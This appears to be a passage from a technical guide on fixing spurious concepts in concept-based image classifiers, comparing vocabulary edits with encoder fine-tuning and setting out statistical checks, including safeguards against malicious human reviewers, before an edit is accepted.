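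ProtoPDebug has one advantage over CBDebug because it lets a user forbid a concept for some classes and allow it for others. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf but useful for recognising winter. CBDebug treats a removed concept as spurious for the whole task, so it can't make this distinction.

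## Choosing between an edit and fine-tuning the encoder

An edit to the vocabulary or the prediction layer can regroup or drop distinctions that the encoder already makes, but it can't add new ones because it leaves the encodings unchanged. Fine-tuning the encoder can add them, but it takes more compute and may change what the reviewed concepts mean.

### What each can repair

No edit can separate two kinds of object that have identical encodings. More often, the encodings overlap only partly. As an invented example, suppose a single number in the encoding distinguishes dark blue from purple. It averages 0 for dark blue objects and 1 for purple ones, and follows a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the colours are equally common, the best border is at 0.5 and puts 84% of objects on the correct side. Better exemplars can move the border there but can't raise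 the 84%. Fine-tuning the encoder would raise it to 98% if it halved the standard deviation.

A test in *Neural Concept Binder* compares a fault in the table with a fault in the encoder. The developers trained a decision tree to predict the properties of CLEVR objects from their symbols. They then repeated the test with k-means, a simpler clustering method, and with an encoder trained for only 50 passes through the pictures instead of at least 500.

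| Objects used to train the tree | Full Binder | Simpler clustering | Undertrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.6% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| 50 | 94.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| 200 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| 2,000 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 95.2% |

With the simpler clustering, the tree did badly on 20 objects but caught up completely with 2,000. With the undertrained encoder, it never quite caught up. One would expect this if the clustering had only scattered the information over more symbols, while the encoder had lost some of it. But the final gap of two points is smaller than the variation between runs.

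### Editing on top of a poor encoder

The Binder's Sudoku results suggest a much larger effect. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved after the simulated human's edits. An asterisk in the paper marks results that leave out Binders with poor encoders.

| Pictures | Binders included | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | All | 3.23 | 36.19 | 44.80 | 48.97 |
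| CLEVR | Without poor encoders | 4.84 | 54.00 | 66.69 | 72.68 |
| CLEVR-Easy | All | 54.41 | 64.00 | 67.07 | 70.10 |
| CLEVR-Easy | Without poor encoders | 50.81 | 62.00 | 66.40 | 70.43 |

The average rose from 44.80% to 66.69% because the Binder's developers left some runs out of it. They did not repair any encoder for these results, and left fine-tuning to existing methods.

The published averages and spreads are consistent with one of three Binders having been removed. On CLEVR with five examples, that Binder must have solved about 1% of the puzzles (3 × 44.80 − 2 × 66.69), and the other two about 45% and 88%. By the same calculation, the tree gave the wrong digit for about 12% of single pictures with this Binder, enough to make it fail on nearly every grid of 51. The simulated reviewer used true property labels, but its deletions still didn't fix this Binder. Adding concepts might have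 helped, but the reviewer only deleted them.

On CLEVR-Easy, the calculation gives about 68% for the Binder the developers excluded and 36% and 97% for the two they kept. They had therefore excluded the middle one and kept the worst, although they write that a person can easily spot a poor encoder with similarity inspection. A team that trains several encoders and keeps the best should also compare them on the task itself.

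### Ten scenarios with a known spurious concept

An edit can compete with further training when the encodings already contain what the task needs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the two in ten scenarios built from MetaShift. In one, every training picture of a bed also contained a dog, and every test picture of a bed contained a cat. The models used 170 visual concepts to distinguish five classes. Their encoder was a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, with 50 layers according to the main text and 18 according to the appendix.

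The spurious concept was known from the design, so no reviewer took part. The edits were pruning, with and without rescaling. The table gives average accuracy for the standard model and for the variant with an extra connection from the encoder to the answer.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| With extra connection | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

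The separate results in the appendix give slightly different averages, for example 0.845 instead of 0.861.

"Fine-tuned" probably refers here to the prediction layer and, in the variant, the extra connection, not to the encoder. The paper never says so outright, but it describes fine-tuning the concept bottleneck model, and in these models the encoder and the concept vectors stay fixed during training. If this reading is right, the encoder was not the problem in these scenarios, since its encodings were good enough for 86% accuracy once the weights above them were suitable.

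Fine-tuning also used pictures from the test setting, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the model on other pictures from that setting. The edit used only the name of the spurious concept, yet it achieved 46% of the gain from fine-tuning, about the same share as the volunteers' removals did in the user study.

Results varied widely between scenarios. In four of the ten, pruning and rescaling came within two points of fine-tuning or did better. When the training pictures showed tables with books and the test pictures showed tables with dogs, accuracy was 0.780 after the edit and 0.720 after fine-tuning. When beds appeared with dogs in training and with cats in the test, the edit changed nothing, while fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.760 to 0.920. Pruning without rescaling lowered accuracy in three scenarios. Each class had about 50 test pictures, so differences of a few points in a single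 scenario mean little.

Edits help less in the variant because its score for a class has two parts:

$$\text{score} = f(c) + r(z)$$

The edit changes $f$, which uses the concept values $c$, but not the extra connection $r$, which uses the encoding $z$ directly. Suppose a dog in the image adds 3 to the score for "table" through the concept "dog" and another 1 through $r$. Pruning removes the 3 but leaves the 1, and rescaling doesn't affect $r$ either. Switching $r$ off turns the variant back into the standard model, but lowers accuracy if the vocabulary is incomplete. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 0.680 with the connection and 0.520 without it.

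### What each costs

| | Editing the table or prediction weights | Fine-tuning the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Examples for the reviewer to look at | A training set, usually with labels, that suits the intended use |
| Computing | Almost none, unless the prediction layer needs retraining | Hours to days on a graphics processor |
| Undoing it | One change at a time | All at once, from a saved copy |
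| Side effects | Mainly on pictures that involve the edited concepts | Possible for every picture |

Training the Binder's encoder from scratch takes 108 GPU hours, or a little over two days on two processors. Fine-tuning it on the same processors would take only about an hour for ten passes through the pictures, at about six and a half minutes per pass. The team would then have to repeat the clustering, which takes a few hours, and review the new concepts. Larger encoders take longer to fine-tune. A CLIP encoder takes about 1 hour 50 minutes per pass through ImageNet on one processor, or about 18 hours for ten passes.

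Reviewing 2,048 features would also take more than two and a half hours at 4.5 seconds each, the speed of the ImageNet review by Neuhaus and colleagues. The review would have to be repeated each time fine-tuning makes the old verdicts unreliable.

### How fine-tuning changes what a concept means

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how well a vocabulary survives fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the encodings of an unmodified CLIP encoder. They then fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet and applied the old autoencoder to the new encodings. They used three measures:

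- **Similarity** (centred kernel alignment) compares the arrangement of pictures in the two sets of encodings. It is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly resized copy of the other.
- **Unexplained variance** is the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the encodings, divided by the error from always guessing the average encoding. A value above 1 is worse than that guess.
- **Feature overlap** is the share of active features that are the same before and after fine-tuning.

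The table also shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on four related sets with unusual pictures, such as sketches. The accuracies for standard fine-tuning and for averaged weights come from earlier papers.

| Encoder | Similarity | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | ImageNet | Unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
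| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change in the encodings | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

After standard fine-tuning, the old vocabulary was useless. Only about a fifth of the active features stayed the same, so a decision about the feature named "ladder" might now apply to something else. Nobody rechecked whether the names still fit, but the reconstruction error was so large that a team should assume they don't.

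High similarity alone doesn't prove that the names are still correct. If fine-tuning rotated the toy colour block a quarter turn clockwise, all distances between objects would stay the same, and the similarity would be 1. But an object at (0, 4), the exemplar of purple-1, would move to (4, 0), the exemplar of red, and would be labelled red in the old table.

SAE-FT, the method that Morelli and colleagues introduce, keeps the old features usable by adding a penalty to the training loss:

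$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0} |s_k|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in a picture's encoding, $\Delta s$ the change in its feature values, $W_d$ the autoencoder's decoder and $p$ the number of features. The first term penalises changes that the old features can't express. The second penalises features that are active now but had a value $s_k^0$ of zero in the original encoder. The encoder can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. For example, the original model called one picture of a pirate ship a schooner. Fine-tuning strengthened the "pirate ship" feature in that picture and weakened the "schooner" feature without removing it.

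This makes SAE-FT attractive for a vocabulary that people have already reviewed, but it is hardly more accurate than fine-tuning with the simpler penalty on any change. About a fifth of the active features still differ, so some review is still needed. SAE-FT's penalty also does not suppress a spurious concept that the original encoder already used. If "water" was already active for seabirds, fine-tuning can strengthen it.

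Standard fine-tuning can have severe side effects. In a larger CLIP model, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 84.7% but lowered average accuracy on the unusual pictures from 72.0% to 65.2%.

Fine-tuning helped most where the original model was weak. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the F1 score rose from 8.7 out of 100 to 47.2 with standard fine-tuning and to 49.6 with SAE-FT. Part of this gain may come from the prediction layer rather than the encoder, since fine-tuning trained both, while the original model used only class names. The comparison doesn't include a frozen encoder with a newly trained prediction layer, an option that takes less compute and that a team would want to rule out first.

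### Carrying a concept edit into the weights

Some methods let a person or a program choose the edit in terms of concepts and then change the weights of an ordinary classifier, which has no concept vocabulary. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, do this with a temporary concept model. Their method, CBM-HNMU, has four steps:

1. Find the classes that the classifier most often confuses on validation pictures.
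2. Train a small linear model to imitate the classifier's answers for these classes. Its inputs are scores for text concepts, which CLIP computes from the picture regions that the classifier responds to.
3. Estimate which concepts lower the score of the correct class or raise that of a wrong one, and set the weights of the worst to zero.
4. Train the original classifier to imitate the edited linear model on the confused classes and its own earlier answers on all the others.

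The fourth step keeps the total probability of the confused classes the same. Suppose the classifier gave "sword lily" and "bougainvillea" a combined probability of 0.9. If the edited model splits the two 70 to 30, the classifier's training targets are 0.63 for sword lily and 0.27 for bougainvillea.

In one case, the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" for sword lilies. The classifier then stopped misclassifying a sword lily as a bougainvillea, and the importance of the related image region fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

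Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset, by between 0.17 and 2.64 points. In the six combinations where Xiong and colleagues also tested removing concepts at random, random removal raised accuracy by an average of 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for the chosen concepts. Part of the gain therefore comes from the rest of the procedure, perhaps because the classifier trains on pictures it hasn't seen before. The main comparisons don't include ordinary fine-tuning on the same validation pictures, so it's unclear from them whether editing concepts is better than fine-tuning. The gains also shrank when the method edited all classes at once.

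Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, avoids retraining and leaves the encoder unchanged. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the encodings, and the method then rescales the weights of the prediction layer. To suppress a feature, it replaces the weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to class $i$ with

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to unit $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a class has weights of 2 and 1 on two units, and the feature contributes 0.8 to the first and 0.1 to the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become 0.4 and 0.9.

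Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. This shows precise control, but disabling a class is easier than removing a spurious concept from a class that should keep working. Suppressing a "tower" feature shared between classes had more mixed effects. It lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws.

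The formula also has a weakness when units mix information. In the earlier example of two units, $u_1 = s + w$ and $u_2 = s - w$, the water background $w$ contributes equally to both except for its sign, which the formula ignores. The formula therefore shrinks both weights by the same factor. This reduces the influence of the bird and the water by the same proportion, so the model still depends on the water as much as before relative to the bird. Flovik tested the method on small datasets and leaves edits to deeper layers for future work.

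### An earlier way to rewrite the encoder

A method from 2021 changed the encoder itself without ordinary fine-tuning. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted a classifier to treat snowy roads as roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and recorded how one layer of the network processed both versions. The input $k$ to that layer came from the snowy version and the desired output $v$ from the original. In its simplest form, for a linear layer with weights $W$, the edit is

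$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The new layer turns $k$ into exactly $v$, since $W'k = Wk + (v - Wk)$. For any input perpendicular to $k$, the added term is zero, so the output stays the same. The edit resembles a merge because later layers receive the same signal for both kinds of road.

The edit used only one example, a police van, but it reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help, whether it changed one layer or that layer and all later ones. The edit caused three additional errors on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow.

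In a second test, a note reading "iPod" made CLIP mistake household objects for iPods. Editing one layer to treat the word as blank paper corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning that layer and all the later ones also corrected many, but the model came to associate the word with the class of the training example or became worse at recognising real iPods. Santurkar and colleagues fine-tuned on only one example, so the test doesn't show how fine-tuning performs with a normal training set.

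Edits of this kind still work on newer networks. Flovik adapted a similar method from language models to image classifiers, and the adapted method disabled a chosen class about as well as SALVE did.

### A procedure for deciding

No study has compared a vocabulary edit with encoder fine-tuning on the same fault and the same pictures. The repairs below are listed in order, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

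1. **Define the fault.** Write down which distinction the model gets wrong, such as seabirds from other birds on land, and collect labelled pictures of it. Include pictures that break any known spurious pattern.
2. **Test the encodings.** Train a simple classifier on the frozen encodings to make this distinction, and test it on other pictures. If accuracy is too low but still rises as the training set grows, collect more pictures before blaming the encoder. If it levels off too low, go to step 6.
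3. **Test the vocabulary.** Repeat the test with the concept values in place of the encodings. If accuracy drops sharply, the encoder makes the distinction but the vocabulary loses it. Adding exemplars or undoing a merge may restore it.
4. **Edit the use of the concepts.** If the concept values are good enough, the fault lies in the prediction layer. Remove the spurious concept and try rescaling the remaining weights. If labelled pictures from the intended setting are available, also retrain the prediction layer on them with the encoder frozen.
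5. **Look for a bypass.** If the edit has little effect, check whether the answer also depends on the encoding through another connection. Switch that connection off or retrain it on pictures without the spurious pattern.
6. **Try another encoder.** Run the test from step 2 on other available encoders. Switching requires a new vocabulary, but so does most fine-tuning.
7. **Fine-tune the encoder.** Use pictures in which the spurious pattern is absent or weak, since retraining all of PIP-Net on biased pictures did worse than removal alone. Add a penalty on changes to the encodings if the old vocabulary matters. Save the old encoder, table and prediction layer together, because none of them works properly with the new versions of the others. Afterwards, recompute the exemplars or retrain the autoencoder, and have reviewers look at the concepts again before relying on any earlier verdict.

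## Checking an edit before accepting it

An edit can raise average accuracy and still do harm, for example by removing a concept that only a few pictures need. No published benchmark seems to cover the decision to accept an edit to a vocabulary, but recent work on concept models supplies most of the checks. A team can go through them in this order:

| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the review with pictures reordered and prompts reworded | Verdicts that depend on presentation |
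| Apply removals one at a time on held-out pictures | A harmful removal among useful ones |
| Remove as many concepts at random | A gain that any removal would have brought |
| Measure subgroups as well as the average | Harm to a small group |
| List the pictures whose concepts changed | Side effects that nobody intended |
| Log every change and test the reversal | Mistakes that come to light after acceptance |

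Before starting, the team should write down which results would lead it to reject the edit. It should also set aside some pictures for a final check. If it tries fifty removals and keeps those that help on one set of pictures, it has fitted the edit to that set, so it must confirm the result on the pictures it set aside.

### Repeating the review

The first repeat should keep everything the same, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which tests medical vision-language models, two runs with the same images and prompt gave the same verdict on 57 of 60 questions. If 5% of verdicts change between identical runs and 6% change when the pictures are reordered, the new order has probably had little effect.

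The team can then vary the order and the wording separately. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for models that compare pictures, checks a model's single answer against its answers pooled over every cyclic order of the options. With two concepts, this means showing the reviewer each pair in both orders. If a verdict changes, the concept should stay in the vocabulary until a person has looked at it.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, or have nothing to do with the pictures. Of 38 questions that the medical model answered correctly with the image, it answered 37 correctly without it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a model that preferred an answer naming a park, although it recognised when asked directly that the image didn't reveal the name. Repeating the question may not expose a consistent preference like this. A better test is to show the reviewer blank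 pictures, or pictures of a different concept under the same name. If the verdict stays the same, it probably comes from the name or the prompt.

### Testing removals separately and together

To test a removal by itself, the team applies it to the original model, measures the result on held-out pictures and undoes it before trying the next. The whole edit needs a test too, because removals that are harmless one at a time can do damage together, as with the Binder's four copies of grey.

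In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that correcting only some of the concept values for a single picture can make predictions worse, even when correcting all of them helps. Ten removals have 1,023 possible combinations, too many for most teams to test. A practical compromise is 21 tests: each removal alone, the full edit, and the full edit with each removal left out in turn.

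An edit can also make people's later corrections to the model's concept values less useful, and accuracy alone can miss this. In *Measuring What Matters*, a model classifies computer-generated robots by their body parts. After the weight for "has knees" was set to zero, correcting every concept value by hand raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight in the original model. The edit had looked harmless because the model could not detect knees better than chance, training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and test accuracy before any corrections rose.

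### Comparing with random removal

The team should compare the edit with random removals of the same number of concepts from the same list. The volunteers' study did this, and random removal made the models slightly worse. One random draw can do well by chance, so the team needs several. An edit that is no better than random has only a 1 in 20 chance of beating every one of 19 random draws. If the edit includes retraining, the team should give the same retraining to the random versions and to a copy of the model with nothing removed.

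Calculating the expected result of random removal also helps. Tapli and colleagues tested a method for cleaning a list in which a quarter of the concepts were random words. They report that 17.9% of the concepts it removed were random words, compared with 13.7% for random removal averaged over ten trials. But about 25% of the concepts removed at random from such a list should be random words. Either the draws were not uniform or the percentages measure something else, so the comparison is weak evidence for the method.

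### Subgroups and individual pictures

Average accuracy can hide a weak subgroup, as the worst-group results for retrained models showed. In the robot benchmark, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot missing from both the training pictures and the concept list. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly, for an average of 86%. Small groups also give noisy results. With 50 pictures and accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about six points.

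A team removing a spurious concept can build a test for the edit. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with an artefact inserted into every class. A model that relies on the artefact does badly on the second set. Accuracy on the clean set shows any "collateral damage", their term for harm to valid concepts that share the same encodings. For endoscopy pictures with an inserted timestamp, accuracy on clean pictures was 83% with a method that suppressed the timestamp's direction in every encoding, and 97% with a version that acted only when it detected the timestamp.

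The next step is to compare the model before and after the edit on each held-out picture, recording the concepts, the answer and the correct label. In the toy colour block, deleting both purples would produce a long list of objects that changed from purple to grey. That list is a warning even if no answer has changed, because a later task may need the colour.

The list also separates harm from benefit. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, do this for corrections to single pictures. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in a picture's loss, the average harm $H$ counts only increases and the average gain $G$ only decreases:

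$$H = \mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta\ell, 0)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\max(-\Delta\ell, 0)]$$

The loss after the change is then the loss before it plus $H - G$. Suppose edit A fixes 40 wrong answers and breaks 10 right ones, while edit B fixes 12 and breaks 2. B does less harm, but A adds a net 30 correct answers and B only 10. Lai and colleagues found the same trade-off in models for breast ultrasound. Training against the worst-case correction reduced harm but reduced gain by more in all 21 comparisons, so choosing a model by harm alone would have been a mistake. A team may still prefer B if newly broken answers are especially serious, but it should decide this before seeing the results.

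Merges need their own check because a merged concept may cover two unrelated things. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable measure, though the paper does not apply it to edits. The measure takes the 15 pictures that activate a concept most, encodes the relevant regions with DINOv2 and divides them into two to six clusters. If the clusters are clearly separate, the concept probably mixes different things, as a merger of red and purple would. An older measure is based on how much a vision-language model's descriptions of the regions vary. It rated two methods among the most mixed, although earlier user studies had found their concepts clear. Alshami and colleagues also measure leakage, duplication and several other properties, and conclude that no single score is enough.

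### When one mistake spoils the whole result

The choice of measure can make the same edit look trivial or dramatic. In CLEVR-Sudoku, one misread picture spoils the puzzle. If each reading has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and errors are independent, the share of solvable puzzles with $m$ pictures is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The three sizes in the table are the ones that the Binder's developers used.

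| Error per picture | 31 pictures | 51 pictures | 71 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 77% | 70% |
| 1% | 73% | 60% | 49% |
| 2% | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| 5% | 20% | 7% | 3% |

In puzzles with 51 pictures, an edit that lowers the error per picture from 2% to 1% raises the share of solvable puzzles by 24 percentage points. Lowering the error from 12% to 8% is a bigger improvement per picture, but it raises the share of solvable puzzles only from 0.1% to 1.4%. A team should report both the error per picture and the share of solvable puzzles, because the second measure alone would hide most of this improvement.

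The formula needs the error rate of one model, not an average over several. After the simulated human's edits, the three Binders for CLEVR misread 3.91% of pictures on average with ten examples per digit. The formula turns this into 13% of puzzles, but the Binders solved 49%. The results with and without the poor encoder make it possible to work out the separate values:

| Binder | Error per picture | Puzzles predicted | Puzzles solved |
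|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 91% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.50% | 46% | 53% |
| 3 | 10.05% | 0.5% | 2% |

The prediction is fairly close for each individual Binder but always slightly too low, probably because errors tend to occur in the same puzzles.

### Reading results from three runs

In this setting, the edits raised the share of solved puzzles from 38.24% ± 26.97% to 48.97% ± 37.13%. The ± values are standard deviations over the three Binders. They are large because the Binders differ. Chance in the choice of the 1,000 puzzles would account for only about 1.5 points.

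Large spreads like these don't show that an edit failed. Suppose three models solve 20%, 40% and 60% of puzzles before an edit and 25%, 44% and 66% after it. Both spreads are about 20 points, four times the average gain of 5. But each model improved by 4 to 6 points, which is a consistent result. The useful quantity is therefore the difference $d$ for each model. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

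$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of models. In this example, $t$ is 8.7. With three models, $t$ has to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The Binder's developers tested the same three Binders before and after editing, so paired scores exist, but *Neural Concept Binder* gives only averages and spreads. Both invented sets of scores for the unedited Binders below match the published figures, apart from rounding.

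| Binder | Edited | Unedited, case A | Change | Unedited, case B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2 | 64.0 | +28.2 | 41.3 | +50.9 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 49.7 | +3.5 | 69.6 | −16.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 3.8 | −2.2 |

The published figures don't show whether the edits helped every Binder or helped one and harmed two.

The published figures do limit how strong the evidence can be. The differences vary least if the Binders' scores before and after the edit have a perfect positive correlation. Even then, the standard deviation of the differences is about 12.4 points, which gives $t = 10.73/(12.4/\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.5$, so no pairing consistent with the published figures would make this result significant. The simulated human's edits raised the average in all eight settings, but the four settings for each dataset share the same three Binders, so the eight results are not independent.

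More runs would help distinguish a real improvement from chance. If an edit had no real effect and each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, all three models would improve one time in eight. With six models, all would improve one time in 64. *Measuring What Matters* uses ten runs and paired t-tests. Ten Binder encoders would take about 1,080 GPU hours.

A team with one trained model can use held-out pictures to test whether an edit helps that model, without training ten models. Repeated runs test whether the editing method works in general. Lai and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. They resample the pictures with replacement 1,000 times, keep each picture's results from both models together, and recompute the difference each time. For their ultrasound models, the resulting range covers chance in the choice of pictures but not in training, so a team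 would have to repeat the test after retraining the encoder.

### Careless and malicious reviewers

A reviewer can have good average accuracy and still get the most important concepts wrong. In the robot benchmark, a language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of questions about concept values correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain that perfect answers would have given, but the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that needed correction most often. Swapping only their answers about knees also swapped their gains.

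A team should check reviewers on the concepts that affect the most answers. It can also add test concepts to the review whose correct verdict it already knows, such as an exact copy of a concept or a random mixture of exemplars. A reviewer who guesses between two verdicts has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right if there are five test concepts.

A malicious reviewer may know what the checks look for. *Neural Concept Binder* acknowledges that such a reviewer could manipulate the vocabulary, but says that inspection makes it possible to track and mitigate this effectively. The paper doesn't test this claim, which is too optimistic for some kinds of manipulation.

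Inspection works well against crude changes. If someone gives red exemplars the symbol for purple, anyone who looks at the purple concept will see red objects. But a deleted concept leaves nothing to inspect, so finding the deletion requires comparing the current table with the old one. Someone could also change the prediction layer's weights without changing the vocabulary, and inspecting the concepts would not reveal it.

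A false exemplar is harder to spot if the software stores its picture separately from its encoding. Suppose a malicious reviewer adds an entry to the toy colour block that pairs the encoding (3.9, 0.1) with the symbol purple-1 and a picture of an ordinary purple object. The entry looks correct, but a red object at (3.9, 0.2) is now 0.10 from it and 0.22 from the real red exemplar, so the Binder describes the object as purple. Running the picture through the encoder again would expose the false entry, because the picture's true encoding is far from (3.9, 0.1). A wider sample of objects labelled purple-1 would also expose it, because some of them would be red.

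Testing on held-out pictures can catch an edit's effects only if the edit affects some of those pictures. If an edit affects one picture in 1,000, a random set of 500 will contain no affected picture about 61% of the time. The reviewer shouldn't choose the test pictures, because they could easily leave out the affected ones. For high-stakes uses, a second person should compare the old and new tables entry by entry.

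To make that comparison possible, the log should hold the table and prediction weights from before and after the edit, the pictures and prompts that the reviewer saw, the exact version of any reviewing model, and the results of each check. The reviewer should be able to add to the log but not change earlier entries. The team should also reverse the edit on a copy of the model and confirm that every held-out picture has the same concepts and answer as before the edit.
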